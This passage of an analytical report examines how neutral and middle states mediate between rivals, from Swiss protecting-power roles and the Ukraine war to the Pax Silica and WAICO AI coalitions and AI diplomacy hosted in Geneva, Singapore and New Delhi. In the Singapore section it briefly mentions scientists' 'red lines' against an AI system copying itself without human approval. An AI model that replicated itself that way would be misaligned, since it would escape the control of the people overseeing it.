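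Officials have little use for such a channel when they can call each other directly. When Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016, Secretary of State John Kerry was speaking to Zarif by phone within half an hour of hearing the news. They spoke at least five times, and Iran released the crew the next morning. Crisis Group also doubted that a diplomatic channel could stop a clash between warships in time, and proposed a separate military link with a state such as Oman as the intermediary.

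Having a channel also does not ensure that a government will use it early. Iran attacked Israel with drones and missiles in April 2024 and claimed to have given the United States 72 hours' notice. Swissinfo reports that, according to Washington, word came through Switzerland when the attack was already under way.

Pakistan became a mediator in 2026, when the United States and Iran were at war. A former Swiss ambassador argued in Fortune (2026) that the Swiss channel must also stay open, because somebody has to be able to speak to both sides during the fighting. Swissinfo reported that the Swiss ministry described the channel that year as active in both directions, and also noted growing criticism of Switzerland's role in Iran.

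### Russia turns Switzerland down

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and on 28 February Switzerland decided to adopt the European Union's sanctions. It did not join NATO, and it refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine, citing the Hague rule on equal treatment. In August, Ukraine asked Switzerland to represent it in Russia, and the Swiss were ready to do so. On 11 August a Russian foreign ministry spokesman replied that Switzerland had lost its neutral status by joining the sanctions and could neither represent Ukraine nor mediate.

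Taken literally, this is strong evidence that a neutral state loses its usefulness when it sides with a bloc, even if it joins no alliance. But Russia did not apply the principle consistently. Switzerland has been the protecting power for Russia in Georgia and for Georgia in Russia since 2009, and the FDFA still listed both mandates in 2024. The duties are light because each country staffs its own section, but Russia could have ended the mandates if it really thought Switzerland unfit to represent anyone.

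Russia may have had other reasons to refuse. A protecting power for Ukraine would have asked to visit Ukrainian prisoners and asked about civilians Russia had deported. Russia might have turned down any state that offered, and the sanctions gave it a convenient argument against Switzerland.

Switzerland then hosted a conference on peace in Ukraine, at Ukraine's request. About a hundred delegations met at the Bürgenstock resort near Lucerne on 15 and 16 June 2024. The Swiss did not invite Russia, which had already said that it would not come, and China stayed away. Around eighty states endorsed a declaration on nuclear safety, food exports, prisoners and deported children. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended but did not sign. The meeting showed how much support Ukraine had, but it could not settle anything between Russia and Ukraine without Russia there. A second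 conference was supposed to include Russia, but it never took place.

Swiss voters have since had a chance to choose a stricter neutrality. An initiative from the group Pro Suisse and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party would have put "perpetual and armed" neutrality in the constitution. It would have banned sanctions on states at war, except UN sanctions and measures to stop sanctions evasion. It would also have barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. The initiative called for the country to use its neutrality to mediate, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* (2026) explains. The government opposed it.

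Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) reports that 70.1 percent of voters and every canton rejected the neutrality initiative on 27 September 2026. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the country remained neutral and would go on deciding about sanctions case by case. This flexibility suits Switzerland, but a government in a future war can't know in advance whether Switzerland will impose sanctions on it, which makes the country harder to plan on as a go-between.

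### Finland and Sweden in NATO

Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO together in May 2022. Finland became a member on 4 April 2023, but Turkey and Hungary delayed Sweden's entry until 7 March 2024. Both applicants had joined the European Union in 1995 and had taken part in its sanctions on Russia since 2014, so by 2022 they were neutral only in that they belonged to no military alliance.

Finland had still been of some use as a go-between before it joined NATO. Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Helsinki in July 2018, and Finland's president, Sauli Niinistö, had talked to Putin regularly for a decade. On 14 May 2022 Niinistö telephoned Putin to tell him that Finland was about to apply to NATO, in their last known conversation while Niinistö held office. His successor, Alexander Stubb, has had unusually good access to Trump and was among the European leaders who went to the White House with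 President Volodymyr Zelensky in August 2025. Finland lost its regular contact with Moscow but perhaps gained better access to Washington, roughly as Kydd's theory would predict for a state that joins one side.

North Korea is a test further from the war. Sweden has long been the protecting power for the United States in Pyongyang. Its diplomats left in 2020, when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. In September 2024, six months after Sweden joined NATO, they were the first Western diplomats to return. North Korea was by then supplying Russia with shells, so it had good reason to object to a new NATO member. It presumably let Sweden back because it found the embassy useful, as Cuba had when it accepted the Swiss.

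### Who did the work in the Ukraine war

Other states took on most of the tasks that a European neutral might have done, and some did so very quickly.

| Task | Who took it on | First result | Time after the invasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting | Belarus, then Turkey | Talks from 28 February 2022, without a settlement | 4 days |
| Drafting compromises | Turkey and the United Nations | Grain agreement of 22 July 2022 | 5 months |
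| Testing | International Atomic Energy Agency | Staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant from 1 September 2022 | 6 months |
| Carrying messages about prisoners | Turkey and Saudi Arabia, later the UAE | Large exchange of 21 September 2022 | 7 months |
| Custody | Turkey | Five Ukrainian commanders held from September 2022 | 7 months |
| Carrying messages about children | Qatar | Four children returned to Ukraine in October 2023 | 20 months |
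| Representing Ukraine in Russia | No state is known to have done so | None | – |

Turkey is a NATO member and sold armed drones to Ukraine, but it did not join the sanctions on Russia and it bought a lot of Russian gas. This was more hedging than neutrality. Turkey also controls the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, which made it the natural partner for an agreement on Ukrainian grain. Russia and Ukraine would not sign the same document, so each signed a separate one with Turkey and the United Nations. Inspectors from all four then checked the ships near Istanbul. Nearly 33 million tonnes of food left Ukrainian ports in a year. Switzerland is landlocked, so it could not have offered control of a shipping route even if Russia had trusted it.

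Russia ended the grain agreement on 17 July 2023. By then Ukraine had driven the Russian navy from the western Black Sea, and it opened its own shipping route along the coast. Within months, this military success allowed Ukraine to export grain at a similar rate without a mediator.

Turkey was a less reliable custodian. In the exchange of September 2022, Russia released 215 Ukrainians in return for 55 Russian soldiers and Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician close to Putin. Five of the 215 were commanders from the siege of Mariupol, whom Turkey agreed to hold until the war ended. In July 2023 it let them fly home with Zelensky, and Russia protested that this broke the terms. India, by contrast, had refused in 1954 to release the prisoners in its custody on its own authority.

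Russia and Ukraine had been exchanging prisoners since March 2022, often through direct contact between officials. The UAE became the most regular intermediary from January 2024, and by August 2025 its foreign ministry counted 17 exchanges involving 4,641 people. Russian and Ukrainian delegations held direct talks in Istanbul on 16 May 2025, for the first time in three years, and later that month each side released 1,000 people in the largest exchange up to then.

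The political negotiations moved to places the United States chose. Saudi Arabia hosted American and Russian ministers in Riyadh on 18 February 2025, and Trump received Putin at an air base in Alaska on 15 August. In October the two agreed to meet in Budapest, although Hungary belongs to both NATO and the European Union, but Trump soon cancelled. The United States was far less neutral than Switzerland, since it was supplying Ukraine with intelligence and had its own sanctions on Russia. Russia dealt with it because it could offer or withhold things that Russia wanted.

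Geneva also came back into use when American and Ukrainian officials met there on 23 November 2025 to revise an American peace plan. Russia, Ukraine and the United States then held two rounds of talks in Abu Dhabi in January and February 2026, and a third in Geneva on 17 and 18 February. Russia accepted Switzerland as a venue while the sanctions were still in force, three and a half years after rejecting it as a representative. The Geneva round produced no breakthrough, and the three governments did not meet again for nine months.

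The talks resumed in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. Meduza's *Three days of Ukraine peace talks and diplomatic meetings* (2026) reports that the only agreement announced was for the "largest prisoner exchange of the war". Officials in Kyiv said unofficially that Russia had refused to discuss a ceasefire or territory. The American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, then saw Putin in Moscow and Zelensky in Dublin on the same day. In October, a local truce around the occupied city of Oleshky had let some residents leave and supplies enter, according to PBS News' *Russia-Ukraine peace talks led by U.S. will look at security guarantees* (2026). By 17 November, Euronews' *Russia plays for time as Europe and US push for direct peace* (2026) described Russia as stalling.

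The absence of European neutrals seems to have hardly delayed negotiations. Turkey hosted the Russian and Ukrainian foreign ministers two weeks after the invasion. The three-year gap in direct talks from 2022 to 2025 had to do with disagreement over terms, since Turkey was willing to host throughout.

### What nobody replaced

Ukrainians in Russia still have no state formally responsible for helping them. The two countries' human rights offices pass on lists and letters, and the Red Cross visits some prisoners but has complained for years that it cannot reach many others. A protecting power might not have got further, because Russia could have kept that power's diplomats out of the camps too.

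Ceasefire monitoring is the larger gap. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the CSCE, had unarmed observers in eastern Ukraine from 2014. The Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini led its negotiations on the two Minsk ceasefires. Russia refused to extend the observers' mandate when it ran out in March 2022, and no other body has put a comparable mission on the front line. The OSCE still decides by consensus, and Thomas Bürgisser, a historian at Dodis, says in Swissinfo's *50 years of the Helsinki Accords* that it has "never been as blocked as it is today".

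The N+N group used to draft compromises under the consensus rule. Marianne von Grünigen, who led the Swiss delegation at the end of the Cold War, told Swissinfo that the group dissolved with the blocs after 1990. It was therefore gone long before Finland and Sweden joined NATO. Switzerland chairs the OSCE in 2026 and can still propose texts, but a neutral state's draft is little help when a major power prefers no agreement, as Russia mostly has since 2022.

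### War and absorption together

The Ukraine war is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when neutral states move towards a bloc, but the effects of that move are hard to separate from the effects of the invasion itself. The invasion led Switzerland to impose sanctions and Finland and Sweden to join NATO. It also made Russia suspicious of Europeans in general and gave Ukraine good reason to want allies more than mediators. If Switzerland had stayed out of the sanctions, Russia might have accepted it in August 2022, or might have found another objection.

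Comparing the European states helps only a little. Austria kept its constitutional neutrality but applied the sanctions as a member of the European Union. Its chancellor, Karl Nehammer, visited Putin in April 2022 but achieved nothing. Serbia, which declared itself militarily neutral in 2007, refused to impose sanctions and still got no role comparable to Turkey's. That suggests staying out of the sanctions was not enough to gain such a role, although Serbia also had much less to offer than Turkey.

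The states that Russia did accept included a NATO member, three Gulf monarchies and its main Cold War rival. Most of them had avoided sanctions, and all had money, territory or influence that one or both sides needed. This supports the view that rivals can find another host or messenger when they want one. It is much weaker evidence about technical work, because nobody in the war had to replace a laboratory whose measurements both sides had come to trust over many years. The atomic agency could send staff to Zaporizhzhia within six months because it already existed and both countries belonged to it.

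## Pax Silica, the World AI Cooperation Organization and the states asked to choose

The UAE and Qatar, which stood in for Europe's neutrals as mediators during the Ukraine war and helped bring prisoners and children home, have since joined Pax Silica. The United States formed this coalition in December 2025 to secure the minerals, factories and equipment that AI depends on. China founded a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2026. A month later, a leaked draft letter showed that American officials were preparing to tell other governments they could not belong to both.

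### An American supply-chain declaration

No country makes advanced AI chips on its own. The designs are mostly American, the best factories are in Taiwan, the machines that print the finest circuits come from the Netherlands, and China refines many of the minerals. A government that controls one of these steps can delay production for everyone else. China did this with minerals during its tariff war with the United States, as Stanciuc notes in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026).

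Pax Silica is meant to make such pressure harder to apply. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration, which had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The declaration is not legally binding. Stanciuc reports that members get access to shared investment projects and that the group pushes them to coordinate their export controls, the rules on what companies may sell abroad and to whom.

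The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Pax Silica a reversal of earlier American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world, including India, Singapore, the UAE, Switzerland and Austria. It exempted eighteen close partners, including Sweden and Finland but also Ireland, which belongs to no alliance. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Pax Silica instead offers American technology to "trusted partners", and Carnegie found in March 2026 that Washington had not yet attached any licensing requirements to it. A state outside the American alliances could do little about its place under the old rule, but it can sign the Pax Silica declaration, which makes signing attractive even to a government that does not think it is taking sides.

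The money has come more slowly. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. In August it invited bids of up to $50 million for a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, that would let approved shipments clear customs faster. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund the department had spent, or whether it had chosen anyone to build the cargo system.

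Two later documents changed the group. In June, 35 countries signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. On 15 November, ten governments (the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE) signed the San Francisco Declaration and proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. The declaration does not name China but covers economic coercion and unauthorised transfers of technology. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), it imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

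The ten are an inner circle of fewer than half the members. Four of the ten (India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE) are states the United States and China might otherwise have used as hosts or messengers.

### A treaty organisation in Shanghai

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 at a ceremony attended by UN secretary-general António Guterres. According to the summary in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is based in Shanghai. It is meant to promote cooperation on AI and its governance, and to keep AI's development beneficial, safe and fair.

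*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists more practical functions for WAICO, which would harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source software. The ministry's summary describes WAICO's purposes but does not mention dues, voting rules or any limit on joining other groups.

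Most of the members are developing countries. The first 29 included ten from Africa and twelve from Asia, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, as listed in Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

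Governments that sign the WAICO agreement must also ratify it. China's legislature did so on 6 November. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, as Cao and Sun reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). He was still talking about preparations to get the organisation running. WAICO therefore has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica but has so far done less.

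### Where the possible go-betweens stand

In late June, Combs named 21 Pax Silica members in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). That same week, the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it had signed for the European Union as a whole. The table combines these sources with the Chinese lists of WAICO members. A state marked "Not named" is missing from the lists but could have signed, since Pax Silica grew between June and August and the Chinese announcements name only some of WAICO's members.

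| State | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sweden | Yes | No | No |
| Finland | Yes | No | No |
| Austria | Through the EU | No | Not named |
| Switzerland | Not named | No | Not named |
| Saudi Arabia | Not named | No | Not named |
| Brazil | No | No | Yes |
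| Indonesia | No | No | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes |

In August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both WAICO and the Pax Silica Declaration, and the "No" entries for each are based on this.

The split does not follow the old one between neutral and nonaligned states. India and Indonesia, which both helped found the Non-Aligned Movement, have signed with different sides. Serbia, which was part of Yugoslavia when Belgrade hosted the movement's conference, signed with China. Austria's constitution forbids it to join a military alliance, but Pax Silica is not one, and the EU has signed on behalf of all its members. Among the European states in the table, only Switzerland appears to have stayed outside both coalitions.

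### Kazakhstan signs twice

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, the first Central Asian state to do so. Three weeks later its deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

Both decisions fit Kazakhstan's usual foreign policy, which its officials call "multi-vector". The country hedges because it has long borders with Russia and China and belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, but also has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need and wants Western companies to invest in them.

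Kazakhstan also has some record as a go-between. Iran and six world powers held nuclear talks in Almaty in 2013, and Russia, Turkey and Iran began a series of talks on Syria in Astana in 2017. Since 2019 Kazakhstan has housed the International Atomic Energy Agency's reserve of uranium fuel, which countries can buy if their normal supplies fail. The reserve is a modern example of custody, and the agency's members accepted its placement in a country allied to Russia.

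On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Stanciuc's summary of the report quotes the letter's central line, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The drafters described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". They urged governments to choose deliberately and wrote that they could not combine Pax Silica with a conflicting initiative. The letter does not mention China, but Reuters reported that Kazakhstan's second signature had caused alarm in Washington.

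The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The leak may have had much of the letter's effect anyway, because all 35 governments could now read in the press what Washington thought.

More than three weeks after the leak, *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from Azattyq Asia, the Central Asian service of Radio Free Europe, still described Kazakhstan as the only country in both groups and reported that it was under pressure to decide. Since then there have been only faint clues about its choice. Guo's figure of 38 founding members in November was higher than the number that had signed by the end of July, so he was not reporting a drop in membership, although he might have counted a state that had signed and then changed its mind. Kazakhstan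 did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did Sweden, Finland or most of the other Pax Silica members, so its absence is not evidence of punishment.

### The case for making states choose

Washington argues that Pax Silica's members must be able to trust one another. To coordinate export controls, each has to tell the others which goods it is watching and which companies it suspects. The controls are also only as strong as those of the most careless member, because a buyer who cannot get a chip in Japan will look for one elsewhere. A government that has also made promises to Beijing might pass on what it learns, or grant an exception when China asks for one. Its partners would then share less with everyone.

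This worry is reasonable for a country that handles advanced chips or confidential plans, but it is harder to see how it applies to all 35 governments on the mailing list. By ITIF's count only 25 had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so at least ten of the 35 had signed nothing more than a statement of "common purpose" and "shared vision", and those governments have few secrets to leak. Kazakhstan would mainly contribute minerals, which it can sell to Western buyers while still attending standards meetings in Shanghai.

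WAICO membership is also a poor guide to how closely a country works with China. The UAE has not joined, yet Carnegie describes concern in the United States that the country increasingly works with China on AI. A rule against dual membership would apply to Kazakhstan, which has publicly signed up to both groups, but not to a government that joins only Pax Silica and buys Chinese equipment. Officials worried about leaks would do better to ask each member what it does with American technology.

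The stronger argument for the letter is political. Pax Silica has no legal force, and most of its benefits are still promises. If governments can sign it without giving anything up and then sign China's agreement as well, their signatures are weak evidence of commitment. If members had to give something up, the United States would learn which partners it could count on, but some governments might leave or never join. American officials evidently knew this when they drafted a letter that invited governments to reconsider.

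### Beijing's objection

Chinese critics present Pax Silica as an attempt to divide the world. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and politicising the supply chain. It argued that shutting China out would raise costs, slow innovation and make companies lose markets, and that a few countries should not decide how AI is governed. Guo took a milder line on WAICO, welcoming any country that wanted to join.

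The economic point is sound, since dividing a supply chain means building some factories twice, and firms in the smaller half lose customers. But China has used its own control of minerals to pressure other countries, which weakens its complaint about politics in the supply chain. It also has practical reasons to welcome states that already belong to an American group. A new organisation needs members, and these states are more valuable recruits than those with no alternative. Beijing has no need to make states choose while Washington is being blamed for doing so.

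China's position has not faced a hard test either, because WAICO has no inspections or confidential programmes that a Pax Silica member could compromise. If it adds them, Chinese officials may become as suspicious of states that belong to both groups as American officials are.

### What the states in between want

Most governments outside the two rivals are less interested in mediating than in getting chips, computing power and models on tolerable terms. A paper from Chatham House, a London policy institute, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), accepts that they cannot avoid depending on American and Chinese technology. It recommends four ways for them to gain more control:

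- **Specialising** in a particular part of the supply chain
- **Aligning** with one of the two AI superpowers
- **Sharing sovereignty** with other countries to gain influence
- **Hedging** by using AI capabilities from several countries

The paper is about control over technology, and its advice looks different when one asks which strategy leaves a state useful to both rivals.

Specialising can help, because both sides have a reason to stay on good terms with a state that supplies something they need. Turkey's control of the Black Sea straits had this effect in the grain agreement. But specialising also exposes the state to pressure. The Netherlands has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the United States has spent years pressing it not to sell them to China.

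A state that aligns with Washington loses the most trust in Beijing, though American officials may become more willing to listen to it. If Kydd is right, such a state could bring the Americans bad news and be believed, provided it still knew enough about Chinese intentions.

Sharing sovereignty gives small countries more weight, but it also commits them to common positions. When the Commission signed for the EU, it signed for Austria as well as for France and Germany. Austria can still offer Vienna for talks, but it is harder for it to present itself as uninvolved, as it was after 2022, when it applied the EU's sanctions on Russia.

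The draft letter is only a partial threat to hedging. Chatham House uses the word to mean buying AI from different countries, which a government can do without joining WAICO. India is a likely example. It signed both American declarations and hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and Carnegie expects American suppliers there to compete with Indian ones as well. Carnegie also advises the State Department to avoid coercion, presumably because India has alternatives.

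A government that has to choose will compare what each side offers. Kazakhstan, for example, must weigh Western investment in its mines against good relations with China, a neighbour that buys much of what it exports. It has little reason to consider what Washington and Beijing would lose if they later wanted a messenger welcome in both capitals, because neither is offering it anything to stay available for that role. This is the best reason to think that states able to mediate could become scarcer than the two rivals would like.

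### How close this comes to an alliance

*Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, calls the group an alliance and describes its aim as drawing a political and material perimeter. The group is not an alliance in the strict sense, because no member has promised under Pax Silica to defend another, and any member can leave without breaking a treaty. A signatory could still meet the nonaligned states' 1961 criteria, which did not cover trade. Sweden gave up far more by joining NATO than by signing the Pax Silica declaration on chips.

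A group can become a bloc through supply and membership rules as well as military promises. Pax Silica already concerns supply, and the draft letter would add a membership rule. Brezhnev used Finland's defence treaty against a trade agreement, which suggests that how a stronger partner uses a text deserves more attention than its wording. Pax Silica's commitments are vaguer than Finland's were, which leaves Washington more room to interpret them.

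However, Washington could apply pressure without the declaration, because it licenses exports of advanced chips and can delay a licence for a state that has signed nothing. Switzerland depends on American technology whether or not it joins. To that extent, a signature reflects an existing dependence, just as Sweden's accession to NATO reflected ties that were decades old.

China's treatment of Kazakhstan is the only direct evidence on whether one side will accept a state that has signed with the other. Three weeks after Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, Beijing admitted it as a founding member of WAICO and put the Kazakh minister's name first in the announcement. Washington reacted worse to Kazakhstan joining WAICO than Beijing had to it joining Pax Silica. This is only one case, and China conceded very little by accepting a new member, far less than it would by letting a Kazakh official into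 a Chinese data centre.

The record of the past seventy years suggests that signing Pax Silica should not much affect a state's ability to host talks and carry messages. Gorbachev met Reagan in a NATO country, and North Korea readmitted Swedish diplomats after Sweden had joined NATO. Singapore and the UAE made no commitment comparable to NATO membership when they signed Pax Silica.

The San Francisco Declaration could do more harm than the original one in technical work, which is more delicate. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's purpose as stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. An official from a signatory state might spend one month working out how to keep equipment from China and the next asking China for access to test its models. China could reasonably object to that official, even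 if their government had no military ties to the United States.

The coordinated export controls are therefore more worth watching than the list of signatories. If a Pax Silica member restricted its companies' sales to China at Washington's request, Beijing could make the same argument that Russia made against Switzerland in 2022.

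## Switzerland, Singapore and India as hosts for AI diplomacy

Singapore and India have signed the Pax Silica Declaration and Switzerland apparently has not, but American and Chinese officials or scientists have discussed AI in all three countries since 2024. Attendance alone is weak evidence that a host achieved anything. A host contributes more if it brings together people who would not otherwise have met, or if both sides accept wording there that they could not agree on elsewhere. By the autumn of 2026, the two governments were also discussing AI without a third country as host, in New York, Washington and Shenzhen.

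### Geneva in 2023 and 2024

President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Each side described its view of the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

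Switzerland provided a convenient city for the talks, but Biden and Xi had already decided to hold them, so the same officials would have met somewhere else if not in Geneva. The wording that both governments accepted came six months later in Lima, where the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks may have helped to prepare this agreement, but there is no sign that Swiss diplomats had a part in it.

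Geneva had arguably been more useful in 2023, before the governments were ready to meet. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had held private talks there with Chinese experts in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the talks with both governments' knowledge. The participants might well not have met otherwise, although the organiser deserves more of the credit than the city.

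### Scientists in Singapore

On 26 April 2025 more than a hundred researchers from eleven countries met in Singapore to set priorities for research on AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all sent staff. The Chinese participants included academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and specialists from both countries' AI safety institutes took part. The result, which Singapore published that May, was the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It sorts the work into three areas:

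- **Assessment:** measuring how dangerous a system is, and working out what level of risk should trigger action
- **Development:** building systems that do what their designers intend, and finding ways to prove it
- **Control:** monitoring systems in use and stepping in when they go wrong, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them

The Consensus argues that competitors can share some of this research because an accident would hurt all of them, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. The participants agreed on what to study but set no limits on what anyone may build, and they could not have committed their governments to any.

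Many of them would have been in Singapore anyway, because one of the field's main conferences, ICLR, was meeting there that week. Several of the best known, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, had already met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings of senior scientists, mostly Chinese and Western. The series began at Ditchley Park, an English country house, in October 2023 and moved to Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing the scientists agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. That agreement, reached in the capital of one of the rival powers, went further than what a larger group later agreed on in Singapore.

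None of those four venues was neutral. Neither were the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which began another long-running dialogue on AI and security in 2019. Brookings was still holding discussions on the subject in October 2026, when China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered one.

Singapore brought company staff and people from government institutes together with the academics, and its government published the result. A joint document from Washington or Beijing would have looked like one side's project. Meeting in Singapore was probably also more practical, since Chinese researchers often have trouble getting American visas and some employees of American AI companies are wary of travelling to China.

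### A declaration in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits in February 2026. Each summit produced a text, and the rivals' responses to the texts make a useful comparison.

| Summit | Accepted by the United States | Accepted by China | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
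| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Yes | No | Governments should work out when a model's risks become too severe |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes | AI should be inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Countries should spread AI's benefits through voluntary schemes |

Eighty-eight countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi declaration when India released it on 21 February. It covers seven themes, including skills, access to computing, energy use and science. It proposes several schemes, including a charter on access to AI and a shared collection of tools for making AI systems trustworthy. All are voluntary, and the declaration sets no limits on advanced models.

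India secured the signature of the Trump administration, which had refused to sign France's declaration in Paris, but the New Delhi declaration required very little of the United States. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit on 20 February that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, and his government could endorse the text a day later without contradicting him. In 2023 Britain, a member of NATO, had persuaded both the United States and China to accept a franker statement about AI's dangers.

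India's distance from the United States and China probably does not explain its success. India joined Pax Silica the day Kratsios spoke, and Washington had every reason to be gracious to a new partner. China signed the declaration anyway. It could judge the wording for itself, and it would have gained little by refusing a text about sharing AI that most developing countries liked. The United States and China had also supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly in 2024, so they could already agree on language this general.

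### Geneva's next summit

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), so it was much more inclusive than the talks of 2024. The General Assembly had left two co-chairs to sum up the discussion, so the dialogue was not designed to produce wording that the rivals would have to accept.

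Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, addressed the dialogue on behalf of about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland was chairing. La Télé reports that he wanted AI "firmly anchored" in human rights and warned about arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. China has never belonged to the coalition, and the United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving. Rösti's speech was a reasonable statement of Swiss values, but a government preparing to mediate between China and the United States would probably have chosen a different role.

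Rösti also announced that Geneva would host the next AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the government set out its plans in August. Under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", the summit will deal with AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and with the conditions for using it responsibly. Switzerland also wants to involve developing countries more and to connect rule-making with science and actual use. On a visit to New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, supported wider access to AI and called India a key partner for the summit, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

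The organisers expect to spend nearly six million francs. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) describes this as a rather small budget, though Rösti was confident of success. Sponsors may contribute, but the government says they will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. This rule is sensible because the most likely sponsors include the companies that governments might want to regulate.

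The government chose Fabiola Gianotti to lead the work. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, and few people have more experience of getting scientists from rival countries to work together. She also saw the limits of such work in November 2024, when CERN's member states ended their cooperation agreement with Russia because of the war in Ukraine.

None of the summit's published aims specifically concerns an agreement between the United States and China. If the summit follows New Delhi's example, both countries will attend and sign a broad declaration. Switzerland would help the two rivals more if it also gave their specialists a few quiet days to discuss testing, which would cost very little and require no declaration.

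### The direct channel

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Before the visit, the Carnegie Endowment argued in an article that he was right to discuss AI there, because the newest American models were finding security flaws that experts had missed for decades and Chinese models would soon do the same. It also thought that scepticism about official talks was appropriate. The first result was China's announcement of a dialogue on AI, which gave no date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted afterwards that the United States had published nothing similar.

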